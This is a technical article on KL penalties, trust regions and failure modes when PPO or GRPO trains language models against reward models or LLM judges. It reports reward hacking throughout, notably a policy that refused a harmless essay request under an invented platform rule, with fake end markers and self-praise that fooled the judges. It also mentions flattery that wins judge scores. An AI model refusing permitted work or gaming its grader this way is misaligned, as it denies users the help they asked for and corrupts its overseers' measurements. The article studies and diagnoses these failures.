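# KL penalties and trust regions in reinforcement learning of language models on open-ended text

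## How PPO and GRPO train a language model, and the two models they can be tied to

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by giving its outputs numerical scores and adjusting the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers apply it to a large language model after the model has learned to predict text from a huge corpus, and usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example answers. The usual algorithms are Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek derived from PPO in 2024.

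PPO and GRPO can both change a model a lot, and not always for the better. Engineers limit this change with two constraints. A KL penalty penalizes the model for diverging from a frozen copy of itself, usually saved just before RL began. A trust region limits how far each update moves the model from the version that generated the samples for that update. People often confuse the two, partly because both can use the same measure of distance, but they address different problems.

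### One training step

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The software draws one token, appends it and repeats until the response ends. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. RL researchers call the model, viewed this way, the policy.

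Training repeats a short cycle. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and a scorer gives each finished response a number, the reward. The training code converts rewards into advantages, where an advantage is how much better a response or a token scored than some baseline. Then it changes the model's weights. Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, his textbook on the subject, writes the change as a product of two factors:

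$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

θ stands for the weights, π for the policy, x for the prompt and y_t for the token at position t. The gradient term is the direction in which a small change to the weights makes this token more likely at this point in the text. The advantage A_t sets the size and sign of the step. A positive advantage raises the token's probability, a negative one lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged.

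Subtracting a baseline from the rewards removes a great deal of noise from the update when there are only a handful of samples per prompt. Suppose a scorer gives every response between 6 and 9 out of 10. With raw rewards, the update would push up every response in the batch, and the model would learn only from how much harder it pushed some than others. With a baseline of about 7.5 subtracted, the update pushes down the responses that scored below it. Over infinitely many samples, the subtraction would make no difference, because the probabilities at each position sum to 1 and a constant push on all tokens cancels out.

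Teams often reuse each batch to get more out of it. Lambert puts common practice at one to four gradient steps before the policy generates new samples. From the second step on, the current policy differs slightly from the one that generated the text. PPO and GRPO correct for this by weighting each token by an importance ratio, its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. They also clip the ratio, so a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen far enough if its advantage is positive, or fallen far enough if its advantage is negative.

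### A learned baseline or a group average

PPO learns its baseline by training a value function alongside the policy. This second network predicts, at every token, the reward the full response will receive. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and a correct answer earns 1. Before the city's name appears, the value function predicts 0.6. After the policy writes "Sydney", the prediction drops to 0.1. In the simplest one-step estimate, that token has an advantage of −0.5, while the harmless words before it have advantages near zero. PPO can therefore penalize the specific tokens that lowered the expected reward, provided the value function's predictions are good.

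*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, points out that PPO's value function is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and computation to training. The value function is also hard to train, because the scorer usually rates only the finished response, and the value of each earlier token has to be learned from that one score. A standard PPO run keeps four models in memory: the policy, the value function, the frozen copy for the KL penalty and the model that supplies the reward.

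GRPO drops the value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline, then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, of his course, works an example with four scores for a close relative of GRPO. The same scores in GRPO's formula, with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.18, give this:

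| Response | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +0.25 | +1.39 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.25 | −1.39 |
| C | 0.6 | +0.05 | +0.28 |
| D | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.28 |

Every token of response A then gets an advantage of +1.39, including the tokens of any bad sentence in it. The sign of the advantage depends only on how a response scores relative to the rest of its group. Training makes response D, which scored 0.5, less likely here, but would make it more likely if the others had scored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2.

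*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a checker that awards only 1 or 0, where scores of (1, 0, 1, 0) give advantages of (1, −1, 1, −1). If all four responses are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. This is one reason to sample large groups. DeepSeek's researchers drew 64 responses per question.

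Dividing by the standard deviation can turn small differences in score into large advantages. If four responses score 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69, the standard deviation is about 0.007. The best and worst responses differ by only two hundredths of a point but receive advantages of +1.41 and −1.41, slightly larger in size than those of A and B in the table. Lambert describes this bias for prompts where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, and reports a proposal to remove the division. He also gives an argument for keeping it, which is that a prompt solved by only one sample in many may be the one worth learning from. That argument is weaker for prose graded by a model, because a gap of two hundredths may be only noise in the grading.

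The choice of baseline is separate from the choice of constraint. *OR Else* (2026) calls the advantage estimator and the policy loss "separable design choices", and a method can combine group averages with clipping, with some other limit, or with none.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

Both constraints need a number for the distance between two versions of a model. The common ones are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the total variation distance. For two distributions p and q over the same tokens a, they are

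$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}, \qquad \mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_a |p(a)-q(a)|$$

Imagine a position where only three tokens are possible, and an update that moves their probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With the new distribution as p and the old one as q:

| Token | Before | After | After ÷ before | Term in KL | Term in TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
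| first | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.40 | +0.236 | 0.10 |
| second | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 | −0.081 | 0.05 |
| third | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.50 | −0.069 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | | 0.085 | 0.20 |

Total variation is easier to interpret than KL. Here, it means that a fifth of the probability moved from some tokens to others. Total variation is at most 1, while KL has no upper limit and grows fastest when the new distribution favours tokens to which the old one gave almost no probability. Individual terms in the KL sum can be negative although the total cannot, so software that estimates KL from a single sampled token can return a negative value.

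KL also depends on the order of its arguments. Swapping the two distributions in the table gives 0.092 instead of 0.085, and the difference can be enormous for other distributions. Writers disagree on what to call the two directions. Mao and colleagues call the divergence from policy to frozen copy "forward" KL, while *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on stabilising long RL runs, calls it "reverse" KL. It is safer to identify the direction by checking which distribution the average is taken over.

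Pinsker's inequality states that the square of the total variation is at most half the KL divergence. In the example, these values are 0.040 and 0.043, so the bound is nearly tight. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this inequality to replace a limit on total variation with a limit on KL. It also uses the identity that total variation is half the average distance of the importance ratio from 1, over tokens drawn from the old distribution. For the table, that is half of (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.33 + 0.2 × 0.50), or 0.20 again.

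A response is a long chain of such choices, and its KL divergence is a sum over them. The probability of the response is a product of token probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the log-ratio for the whole response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Averaging over responses that the policy writes gives the formula that Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, state for language models:

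$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{response}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

This is the chain rule for KL divergence, a textbook result. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) gives its general form, in which each term is conditioned on everything before it. The partial texts on which the models are compared come from the model written first in the divergence, which in the formula above is the policy. The derivation in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) shows this explicitly.

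So this direction of KL heavily penalizes a policy for writing responses that are improbable under the frozen copy, but only lightly penalizes it for no longer writing responses the copy would have written. If a policy drops responses that make up half of the copy's probability and keeps the rest in proportion, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats for the whole response. That is a small penalty for dropping so much, though *ARMOR* slightly overstates the point by describing the omission as carrying no penalty. With the arguments reversed, the same omission would make the divergence infinite.

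Natural logarithms give KL in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits, with one nat equal to about 1.44 bits. Machine-learning libraries return natural-log probabilities, so the difference between two of them is in nats. Because the terms add up over the tokens, a KL figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token or per response. For example, a drift of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token response, which makes a typical response from the policy about 150 times as likely under the policy as under the frozen copy.

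### The reference policy and the behaviour policy

The frozen copy is the reference policy. In most runs it is the model after SFT and before any RL, and the KL penalty measures the trained model's total drift from it. The reference policy never receives gradients, but it still requires computation. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts a full pass over every sampled response to obtain the probabilities for comparison.

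The behaviour policy is the version of the model that generated the samples for the current update, so it changes with every batch. It is usually written π_old in papers, and code often stores only the probabilities recorded during generation, not a copy of the model. The trust region is the set of policies close enough to the behaviour policy for its samples to remain a reliable guide to the update.

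When RL begins, the policy, the reference policy and the behaviour policy are all the same model, which may be part of why people confuse the last two. They soon diverge. Suppose each batch makes a stock opening phrase 2 percent more likely, in relative terms. Each update is well below PPO's usual clipping limit of 10 to 20 percent, but after 200 batches a phrase that began at 1 percent probability has reached about 52 percent. Every update stayed inside its trust region, so only a comparison with the reference policy would reveal the change.

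Conversely, a policy may be close to the reference while it learns from samples that a rather different version of it generated several updates earlier. The KL penalty does not affect whether those samples are still informative. Lambert says that clipping limits movement per batch, that the KL penalty limits total drift, and that the two "are not redundant".

In the original GRPO run, DeepSeek's researchers made a single update after each round of sampling, with a KL coefficient of 0.04. If the sampler and trainer compute probabilities identically, every importance ratio in such an update equals 1 and clipping has no effect, as Mao and colleagues observe of the general case. The KL penalty would then be the only one of the two constraints that could affect the update.

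In practice the ratios are rarely exactly 1. Large training systems use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute gradients. Qi and colleagues show that the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights, a problem called the training-inference mismatch. The true behaviour policy is therefore the model as the sampling software runs it, which the trainer can only approximate.

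Some methods replace the starting model as the reference policy during training. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* resets the reference to the current policy at the start of each outer round, and the experiments in *ARMOR* set it to the best model so far, so that the penalty does not pull a much-improved policy back towards a weaker one. In these cases, "total drift" means drift since the last reset.

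The term "trust region" adds to the confusion. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the penalty against the reference a "trust-region penalty", and *The Past Is Not Past* (2026) describes the same objective as maximising return "within a trust region". Neither is a mathematical error, since a penalty on distance is closely related to a hard limit on distance, and one can draw a region around any model. But the guarantee that gave trust regions their name in RL concerns successive policies, not a model frozen thousands of updates ago. KL can measure the distance from either model. *Reparameterization Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), which is about control tasks and not language, has a KL penalty against the behaviour policy. That penalty is zero at the first update on fresh samples, whereas a KL penalty against the reference usually isn't.

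### Where the score comes from

How much the reference policy matters depends on how reliable the reward is. Researchers call the score used in training a proxy reward because it stands in for the quality people want. Reward hacking happens when training raises the proxy reward but leaves real quality unchanged or lowers it.

One source of the proxy is a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. People ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the reward model learned to give preferred responses higher scores. When tested on separate groups of labellers whose preferences were not in their training data, such models predicted those preferences about 70 percent of the time. The labellers agreed with one another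 about 73 percent of the time, so the reward models were close to the limit of achievable accuracy, even though they got about three in ten comparisons wrong.

A second source is an LLM judge, a language model that reads the response, often with a list of criteria, and grades it. A judge can also comment on parts of a response. Cao and colleagues (2024), cited by Mao and colleagues, turned a language model's critiques into rewards for individual tokens and passages.

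The remaining source of reward is a rule, applied by a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs generated code against tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its scores are the hardest to game, though a rule that checks only the final answer gives full reward to a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. The categories can overlap, as when DeepSeek's researchers applied GRPO to mathematics, where a rule was available, but used a reward model trained on the rule's results.

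No program can decide whether an essay, a letter of condolence or a piece of advice is good. Much of what people ask of language models is open-ended generation like this, and its proxy reward has to come from a reward model or a judge.

By contrast, some tasks have a structured action space, where each output must be a valid command in a fixed format. In *Succeed or Learn Slowly*, Papoudakis, Coste and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to operate Android phones. The model receives a goal and a text list of the elements on the screen, and must answer with an action, such as a long press on one of them. They argue that the worry about reward hacking, which leads others to regularise the policy, "diminishes in environments with structured action formats", because the format keeps outputs coherent and valid.

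However, their setting differs from open-ended text in two ways. The format limits what the model can usefully output, and the phone emulator reports whether the task really succeeded. A fixed format alone would not stop a model from exploiting a faulty score with valid taps. Open-ended text graded by a judge has neither protection, because any string of tokens is a legal response and the grade is only one model's estimate of its quality.

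## What goes wrong without constraints, and how it shows during training

RL against an imperfect reward can go wrong in four main ways. The policy can learn to write responses that the reward model or judge overrates. It can lose fluency, or it can stay fluent but write much the same thing every time. Training can also collapse numerically, when a few bad updates ruin the model. These failures often occur together, but they have different causes, and a metric that reveals one can look normal during another.

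Engineers can watch several numbers besides the proxy reward. Gold reward is a more trusted score, from people or a stronger model, that they use only to measure real quality, not for training. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens. The clip fraction is the share of tokens whose gradient PPO's clipping removes, and the gradient norm is the overall size of an update's gradient.

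| Failure | Clearest signs | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting reward errors | Gold reward falls while proxy reward rises | Proxy reward, KL to the reference, response length, the judge's accuracy on existing text |
| Loss of fluency | Coherence ratings fall, KL per token is high | Proxy reward, response length |
| Loss of diversity | Separate responses become alike, entropy falls | KL to the reference, and entropy if only the wording varies |
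| Numerical collapse | Gradient norm jumps and proxy reward drops within a few updates | Clip fraction, if each batch gets only one update |

### Exploiting errors in the reward

A reward model learns from a limited set of responses that people have compared, and it is most accurate on responses like those. RL pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, and eventually the highest scores go to responses unlike any in the comparison data, where the reward model's errors can be large.

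Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, using summaries of Reddit posts. They trained policies with PPO at a range of KL coefficients and asked people to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation against the reward model improved the policies. With more optimisation, people liked the summaries less, although the reward model predicted they would like them more. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences.

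The over-optimised samples in the paper come from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats from the reference. For a summary of about 50 tokens, that is about 5 nats per token, or 500 times the 0.01 nats per token in the previous section's example. The policy's summary of a post from someone who wanted to take up gymnastics included the phrase "negatively effecting long term fitness progress both personally and academically thoght wise".

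Human comparisons are too expensive to trace this rise and fall in detail, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90 percent of those labels, then trained policies against the proxies with PPO. They treated the gold model's score as the true quality of a response, so they could measure quality at every point in training. The design cannot capture errors in the gold model or in the human judgments it was trained on.

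Gold reward rose and then fell. A simple formula fitted the curve:

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta_{\text{fit}}\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here the reference is the policy before RL, and the scale puts its average gold reward at 0. The fitted constant β_fit has nothing to do with the KL coefficient β, though the paper uses the same letter for it. The values α = 0.5 and β_fit = 0.2, chosen here only for illustration, give this curve:

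| KL (nats per response) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.39 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |
| 225 | 15.0 | −0.62 |

Gold reward peaks where its slope, α − β_fit ln d − β_fit, is zero, so ln d = α/β_fit − 1. In the example this is 1.5, which makes d 4.48 and the KL 20.1 nats. Gold reward returns to its starting value where ln d = α/β_fit. Whatever the constants are, d at that point is e times its value at the peak, and the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

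A policy can go well past its best point and still beat the model it started from, as the example policy would at 100 nats, where it has lost more than half of its gain. A team needs to compare checkpoints with one another to see the decline. Gao and colleagues also found that, without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If gold reward peaked at step 300, it would return to its starting value at around step 815.

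A gap between proxy and gold reward does not prove that quality is falling. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent random noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has half the variance of the gold reward. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for high noise. On average, only two thirds of the apparent gain is real, but gold reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in gold reward mainly to the policy's responses moving outside the data the reward model learned from. Larger reward models had a smaller β_fit, so the decline came later and was gentler. Policy size had little effect on the decline, and policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold reward at almost the same KL.

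More preference data also pushes the peak further out, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper bound on the gain in gold reward from a simple model in which the gold rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed:

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

K is the allowed KL, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of gold rewards and p is the share of all responses that are candidates for a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the data cannot support any further gain. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gold reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M. Multiplying the data by 500 therefore adds only ln 500, about 6.2 nats, to the useful KL. These experiments selected or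 reweighted samples from a fixed model and did not train a policy, so 6.2 nats is not a KL budget for a PPO or GRPO run.

### What a KL penalty changed

Gao and colleagues left the KL penalty out of most of their runs and tested it separately. At any given KL from the reference, a policy trained with the penalty had a higher proxy reward than one trained without it, but no measurable improvement in gold reward. The penalty therefore had the same effect on gold reward as stopping an unpenalised run at the distance where the penalised policy settled. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

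In the worked example, a penalty that held the policy near 20 nats would still keep a gold reward of 0.90, which a run with no penalty would eventually lose. But their penalised policy did no better than one stopped at the right time. In practice, timing the stop and choosing the penalty coefficient are both hard without a gold reward.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that human ratings of InstructGPT were best at KL coefficients of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. These ratings are consistent with the penalty acting like early stopping, since a coefficient of 0 would let the policy train past the point where quality peaks, and a coefficient of 2 would keep it very close to the initial model.

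Gao and colleagues noticed that PPO's limit on each update also slowed the policy's drift from the initial model, even though it compares the policy only with a recent version of itself. Limiting drift in this indirect way seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why. A run without a KL penalty may therefore still have a partial limit on total drift, as long as clipping is active.

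### Why KL and length can mislead

KL is a useful measure of progress within one run, but a KL threshold from one method does not carry over well to others. Gao and colleagues compared RL with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL of best-of-n is exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n, so even the best of 1,000 responses is only 5.9 nats from the original model. RL moved much further in KL before it reached similar gold rewards, and before it over-optimised. Some of a policy's drift may be unrelated to the reward, and a small, well-placed change can alter its behaviour a lot.

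The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the related criticism that KL adds up changes in token probabilities regardless of what those changes mean. A policy might start flattering the user and earn a large reward from a judge that scores flattery highly. Its KL from the reference would rise only slightly, so a chart of KL would not reveal the problem.

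Response length is a common warning sign because reward models often score long answers higher. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by having people make small edits that improved summaries. When the improved version was shorter, their larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6 percent of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues cite work by Singhal and colleagues in which responses grew steadily longer during training and much of the apparent improvement came from length.

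A flat length chart is weak evidence that a policy isn't over-optimising, because a policy that gains nothing from longer responses can find other exploits. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The over-optimisation curve from Gao and colleagues also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's comparisons as the measure of quality. Correcting for length in the training objective did not reduce the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

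### When the gold judge is fooled too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, updated the gold-reward design to use LLM judges and GRPO. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored each response as a whole number from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 scored examples to train smaller judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

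Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while the others, the reasoning judges, wrote out their thinking first. The researchers taught the reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and then trained them further with GRPO. They then used the judges to train three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B). GRPO sampled eight responses per prompt, and training lasted up to 1,200 steps, by default without a KL penalty. The gold judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

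Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores fell. A larger judge raised the peak gold score and delayed the decline, but did not prevent it. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge criteria that the gold judge had written for each prompt did not prevent it either.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, gold reward rose slowly for roughly the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. These runs looked the best in the study's charts.

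One prompt asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits worth changing in order to succeed. The Llama policy refused, saying that the platform did not allow it to write essays. It then added a marker meant to look like the end of the response, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The gold judge treated the invented policy as real and gave the response a score of 9. The judge's instructions already required very low scores for text crafted to win a high score, and several further changes to the instructions did not help. The Llama policy used this strategy consistently in the 100 examples the researchers inspected.

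It also worked on GPT-4.1, which in this study judged the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark by comparing each response with one from a fixed baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6 percent on creative writing, between OpenAI's o3 at 92.4 and Gemini 2.5 at 85.2, but only 39.1 percent on the benchmark's harder technical prompts. Another Llama policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on the technical prompts. It inserted false end-of-file markers and made-up requirements, which GPT-4.1 tended to treat as the user's own. The Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 policies trained against the pointwise reasoning judges did not reach the first Llama policy's level.

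A rising gold reward is therefore only as reliable as the gold judge. Here the proxy and gold rewards for the essay agreed, but both were inaccurate. The sudden acceleration late in training was a clue, but an engineer could easily have mistaken it for a breakthrough. Counting refusals on harmless prompts or reading a few dozen responses would have quickly exposed the problem.

The study also gives a good reason not to choose a judge by its accuracy on existing text. Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. "Imitation" in this table means that the judge learned from the gold judge's written reasoning:

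| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold reward late in policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitation | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, with imitation | 89.3 | High |

The smallest judge in the table had the lowest agreement, yet policies trained against it received high gold scores. A judge's agreement on other models' text is little guide to how well it will score a policy when training pushes that policy toward the judge's errors. The high gold scores were also hardly a success, given what the policies wrote.

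Liu and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty would stop the hacking of non-reasoning judges. They trained the Llama policy against the 14-billion-parameter judge with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. According to the gold judge, the policy showed similar reward hacking at every weight. (The paper associates high scores from the training judge with weights "larger than 0.01". This may be a slip for "smaller", since a heavier penalty should make high scores harder to reach.)

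That is fairly strong evidence against relying on a modest KL penalty to fix a bad judge. The range of coefficients tested includes the 0.04 that DeepSeek's researchers used in the original GRPO run, although the same coefficient can have a stronger or weaker effect with a different reward. A large enough penalty would stop the hacking, because it would stop the policy from changing at all. The sweep covered only one starting policy and one judge, which was not one of the reasoning judges, so it doesn't show whether a penalty would have blocked the fabricated refusals.

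### Loss of fluency

A reward model can give a high score to misspelled nonsense, probably because its training data contained very little of it. When nearly every response in the comparisons is fluent, fluency rarely decides which response wins, so the comparisons provide little training signal about its value. RL can then sacrifice fluency for anything that raises the score slightly.

A KL penalty directly discourages this failure. Suppose the reference would write a certain misspelling with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the policy becomes almost certain to write it. That single token adds about 11.5 nats to the KL estimate. A response full of such tokens incurs a large penalty, so the reward would have to be large to outweigh it. Stiennon and colleagues used their penalty partly for a broader purpose, to keep the policy from writing text too different from what the reward model had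 seen in training.

High KL per token and low average probability under the reference model are therefore useful warnings of garbled text, but neither works as a measure of quality among fluent responses. When Stiennon and colleagues used the supervised model's probabilities to predict which of two summaries from an RL-trained policy people would prefer, the predictions were right 50 percent of the time or less. Their reward models were still right 62 percent of the time. RL can also make a metric stop working. ROUGE, a standard score based on word overlap with a human-written summary, agreed with people about 57 percent of the time on summaries from supervised models, but only about 50 percent of the time on summaries from the trained policy.

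Length is no help here. The over-optimised summaries run to a few dozen words, which is an ordinary length for a summary.

The damage can also be much milder than garbled text. *RISE-RL* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on creative writing with rewards from written criteria, then compared the trained models with the original on five aspects of quality. Ordinary RL on these rewards made coherence and style worse than before training. The paper's own method, which adds selective guidance during training, improved all five aspects, so training on criteria does not inevitably cause this decline. A team that watched only an overall score could miss the decline, because gains on other aspects can hide it. Separate ratings for coherence and style, from people or from a judge not used in training, are more informative.

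### Loss of diversity

The usual RL objective is the average reward, which does not reward variety. If one response scores slightly higher than all the others, the best policy under that objective produces it every time. This does little harm when a question has one correct answer, but it is a serious flaw in a model that people use for stories or ideas, even if each response is good.

Entropy is the standard warning sign. At one position in the text it is

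$$H=-\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a)$$

and training code averages it over the sampled tokens. Take the three-token example from the previous section, where an update moved the probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.80 nats. It reaches zero when the policy always picks the same token.

Updates from positive and negative advantages can both raise the reward, but research on RLVR described by Wang and colleagues traces much of the narrowing to the positive ones. Raising the probability of a sampled token takes probability away from every token the policy did not sample, including good ones. When an update instead lowers the probability of a bad token, the alternatives gain probability in proportion to what they already had.

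Stiennon and colleagues wanted their KL penalty to preserve entropy and to deter the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. But KL is a poor way to detect this collapse, because it rises so little when the policy drops responses. A policy that drops 99.9 percent of the reference's responses, by probability, and keeps the rest in proportion has a KL from the reference of only ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Over a 500-token response, that is 0.014 nats per token, which would look like very little drift on most charts.

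Entropy can also mislead, because it measures variety in tokens rather than ideas. A policy that always tells the story of a lighthouse keeper who finds a letter can keep its entropy fairly high by varying the wording. Some loss of entropy is welcome, such as when the policy stops making spelling mistakes.

Comparing whole responses is safer. *RISE-RL* assessed the diversity of sets of six responses to the same prompt across five aspects, and repeated the assessment with the responses in three random orders. On this measure, the model trained with its method gave responses that were 5.8 percent more diverse than the starting model's. A team can run a similar check on a fixed set of prompts every few hundred training steps.

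Responses to different prompts can also become alike. The over-optimised policy of Stiennon and colleagues wrote about gymnastics, a broken fridge and a rent dispute in nearly the same words, and several of its summaries ended in a variant of "pls halp". The Llama policy of Liu and colleagues gave the same fabricated refusal to many prompts. Counting phrases that recur in responses to unrelated prompts would reveal both problems and takes very little compute.

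A lack of variety also hampers GRPO. In a medical example from *RISE-RL*, the starting model left out an important disclaimer in all eight of its responses to a prompt, so comparing them could not teach it to include the disclaimer. If a policy loses variety during training, this problem will affect more and more prompts.

### Numerical collapse

The other three failures can occur while the optimiser works perfectly, but in a numerical collapse the updates themselves go wrong. An update that is too large can move the policy so far that the samples used to compute the update are no longer a reliable guide. The damaged policy then generates the next batch. If nearly all of those responses are bad, the differences between them are mostly noise, and the next update may do more damage.

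*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) describes PPO's clipping as a way to prevent updates large enough to cause this instability. But clipping does not remove every cause, and the paper traces PPO's collapse on long chains of reasoning to the training of the value function. Stiennon and colleagues dealt with a related problem by giving the value function its own network, because its updates could otherwise partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. GRPO has no value function, so it avoids these problems, but it is still exposed to others, including the training-inference mismatch, which a later section covers.

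The proxy reward helps distinguish collapse from reward hacking because it rises during hacking, usually over hundreds of steps, but tends to fall during a collapse, sometimes within a few steps. In a collapse, gold reward falls with it, and KL to the reference may jump at the same time. Entropy can drop towards zero if the policy gets stuck repeating itself, or rise sharply if it starts to pick tokens almost at random. Responses may reach the maximum length because the policy no longer ends them.

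RL does not always cause runaway text, so the rate is worth measuring before RL begins. After supervised training alone, 5 to 10 percent of outputs from Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges were malformed, with problems such as endless repetition. RL reduced this to below 1 percent.

The gradient norm is often the earliest warning of instability, since it is available before the update takes effect. Training code commonly clips gradients, scaling down any whose norm exceeds a set limit. The norm after clipping can look flat while training is unstable, so engineers should log the norm before clipping. A large norm also has other causes, and some researchers use it as a warning of reward hacking.

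The clip fraction is informative only when the policy takes several gradient steps on each batch. On the first step, the importance ratios are still close to 1, so clipping removes almost nothing, even if the resulting update is disastrous. With a single step per batch, the clip fraction would therefore be near zero in both healthy and failing runs. Liu and colleagues split each batch of 1,024 into four mini-batches of 256, so clipping can take effect on the last three steps.

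## Setting a KL penalty against the reference model

With a KL penalty, training maximises the average reward minus a charge for drift from the reference policy:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The coefficient β converts nats of divergence into units of reward. For a given reward, reference policy and β, a single policy maximises this objective, and it has a short formula. The formula explains why the penalty prevents garbled text well but is much weaker against fluent reward hacks, and why a β that works with one reward can fail with another.

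### Deriving the optimum

The derivation below follows Lambert. KL is an average log-ratio over the policy's own responses, so both terms of the objective fit inside one average (leaving out the prompt x to save space):

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

The quantity in brackets is the penalised reward of a single response. Since r equals β ln e^(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

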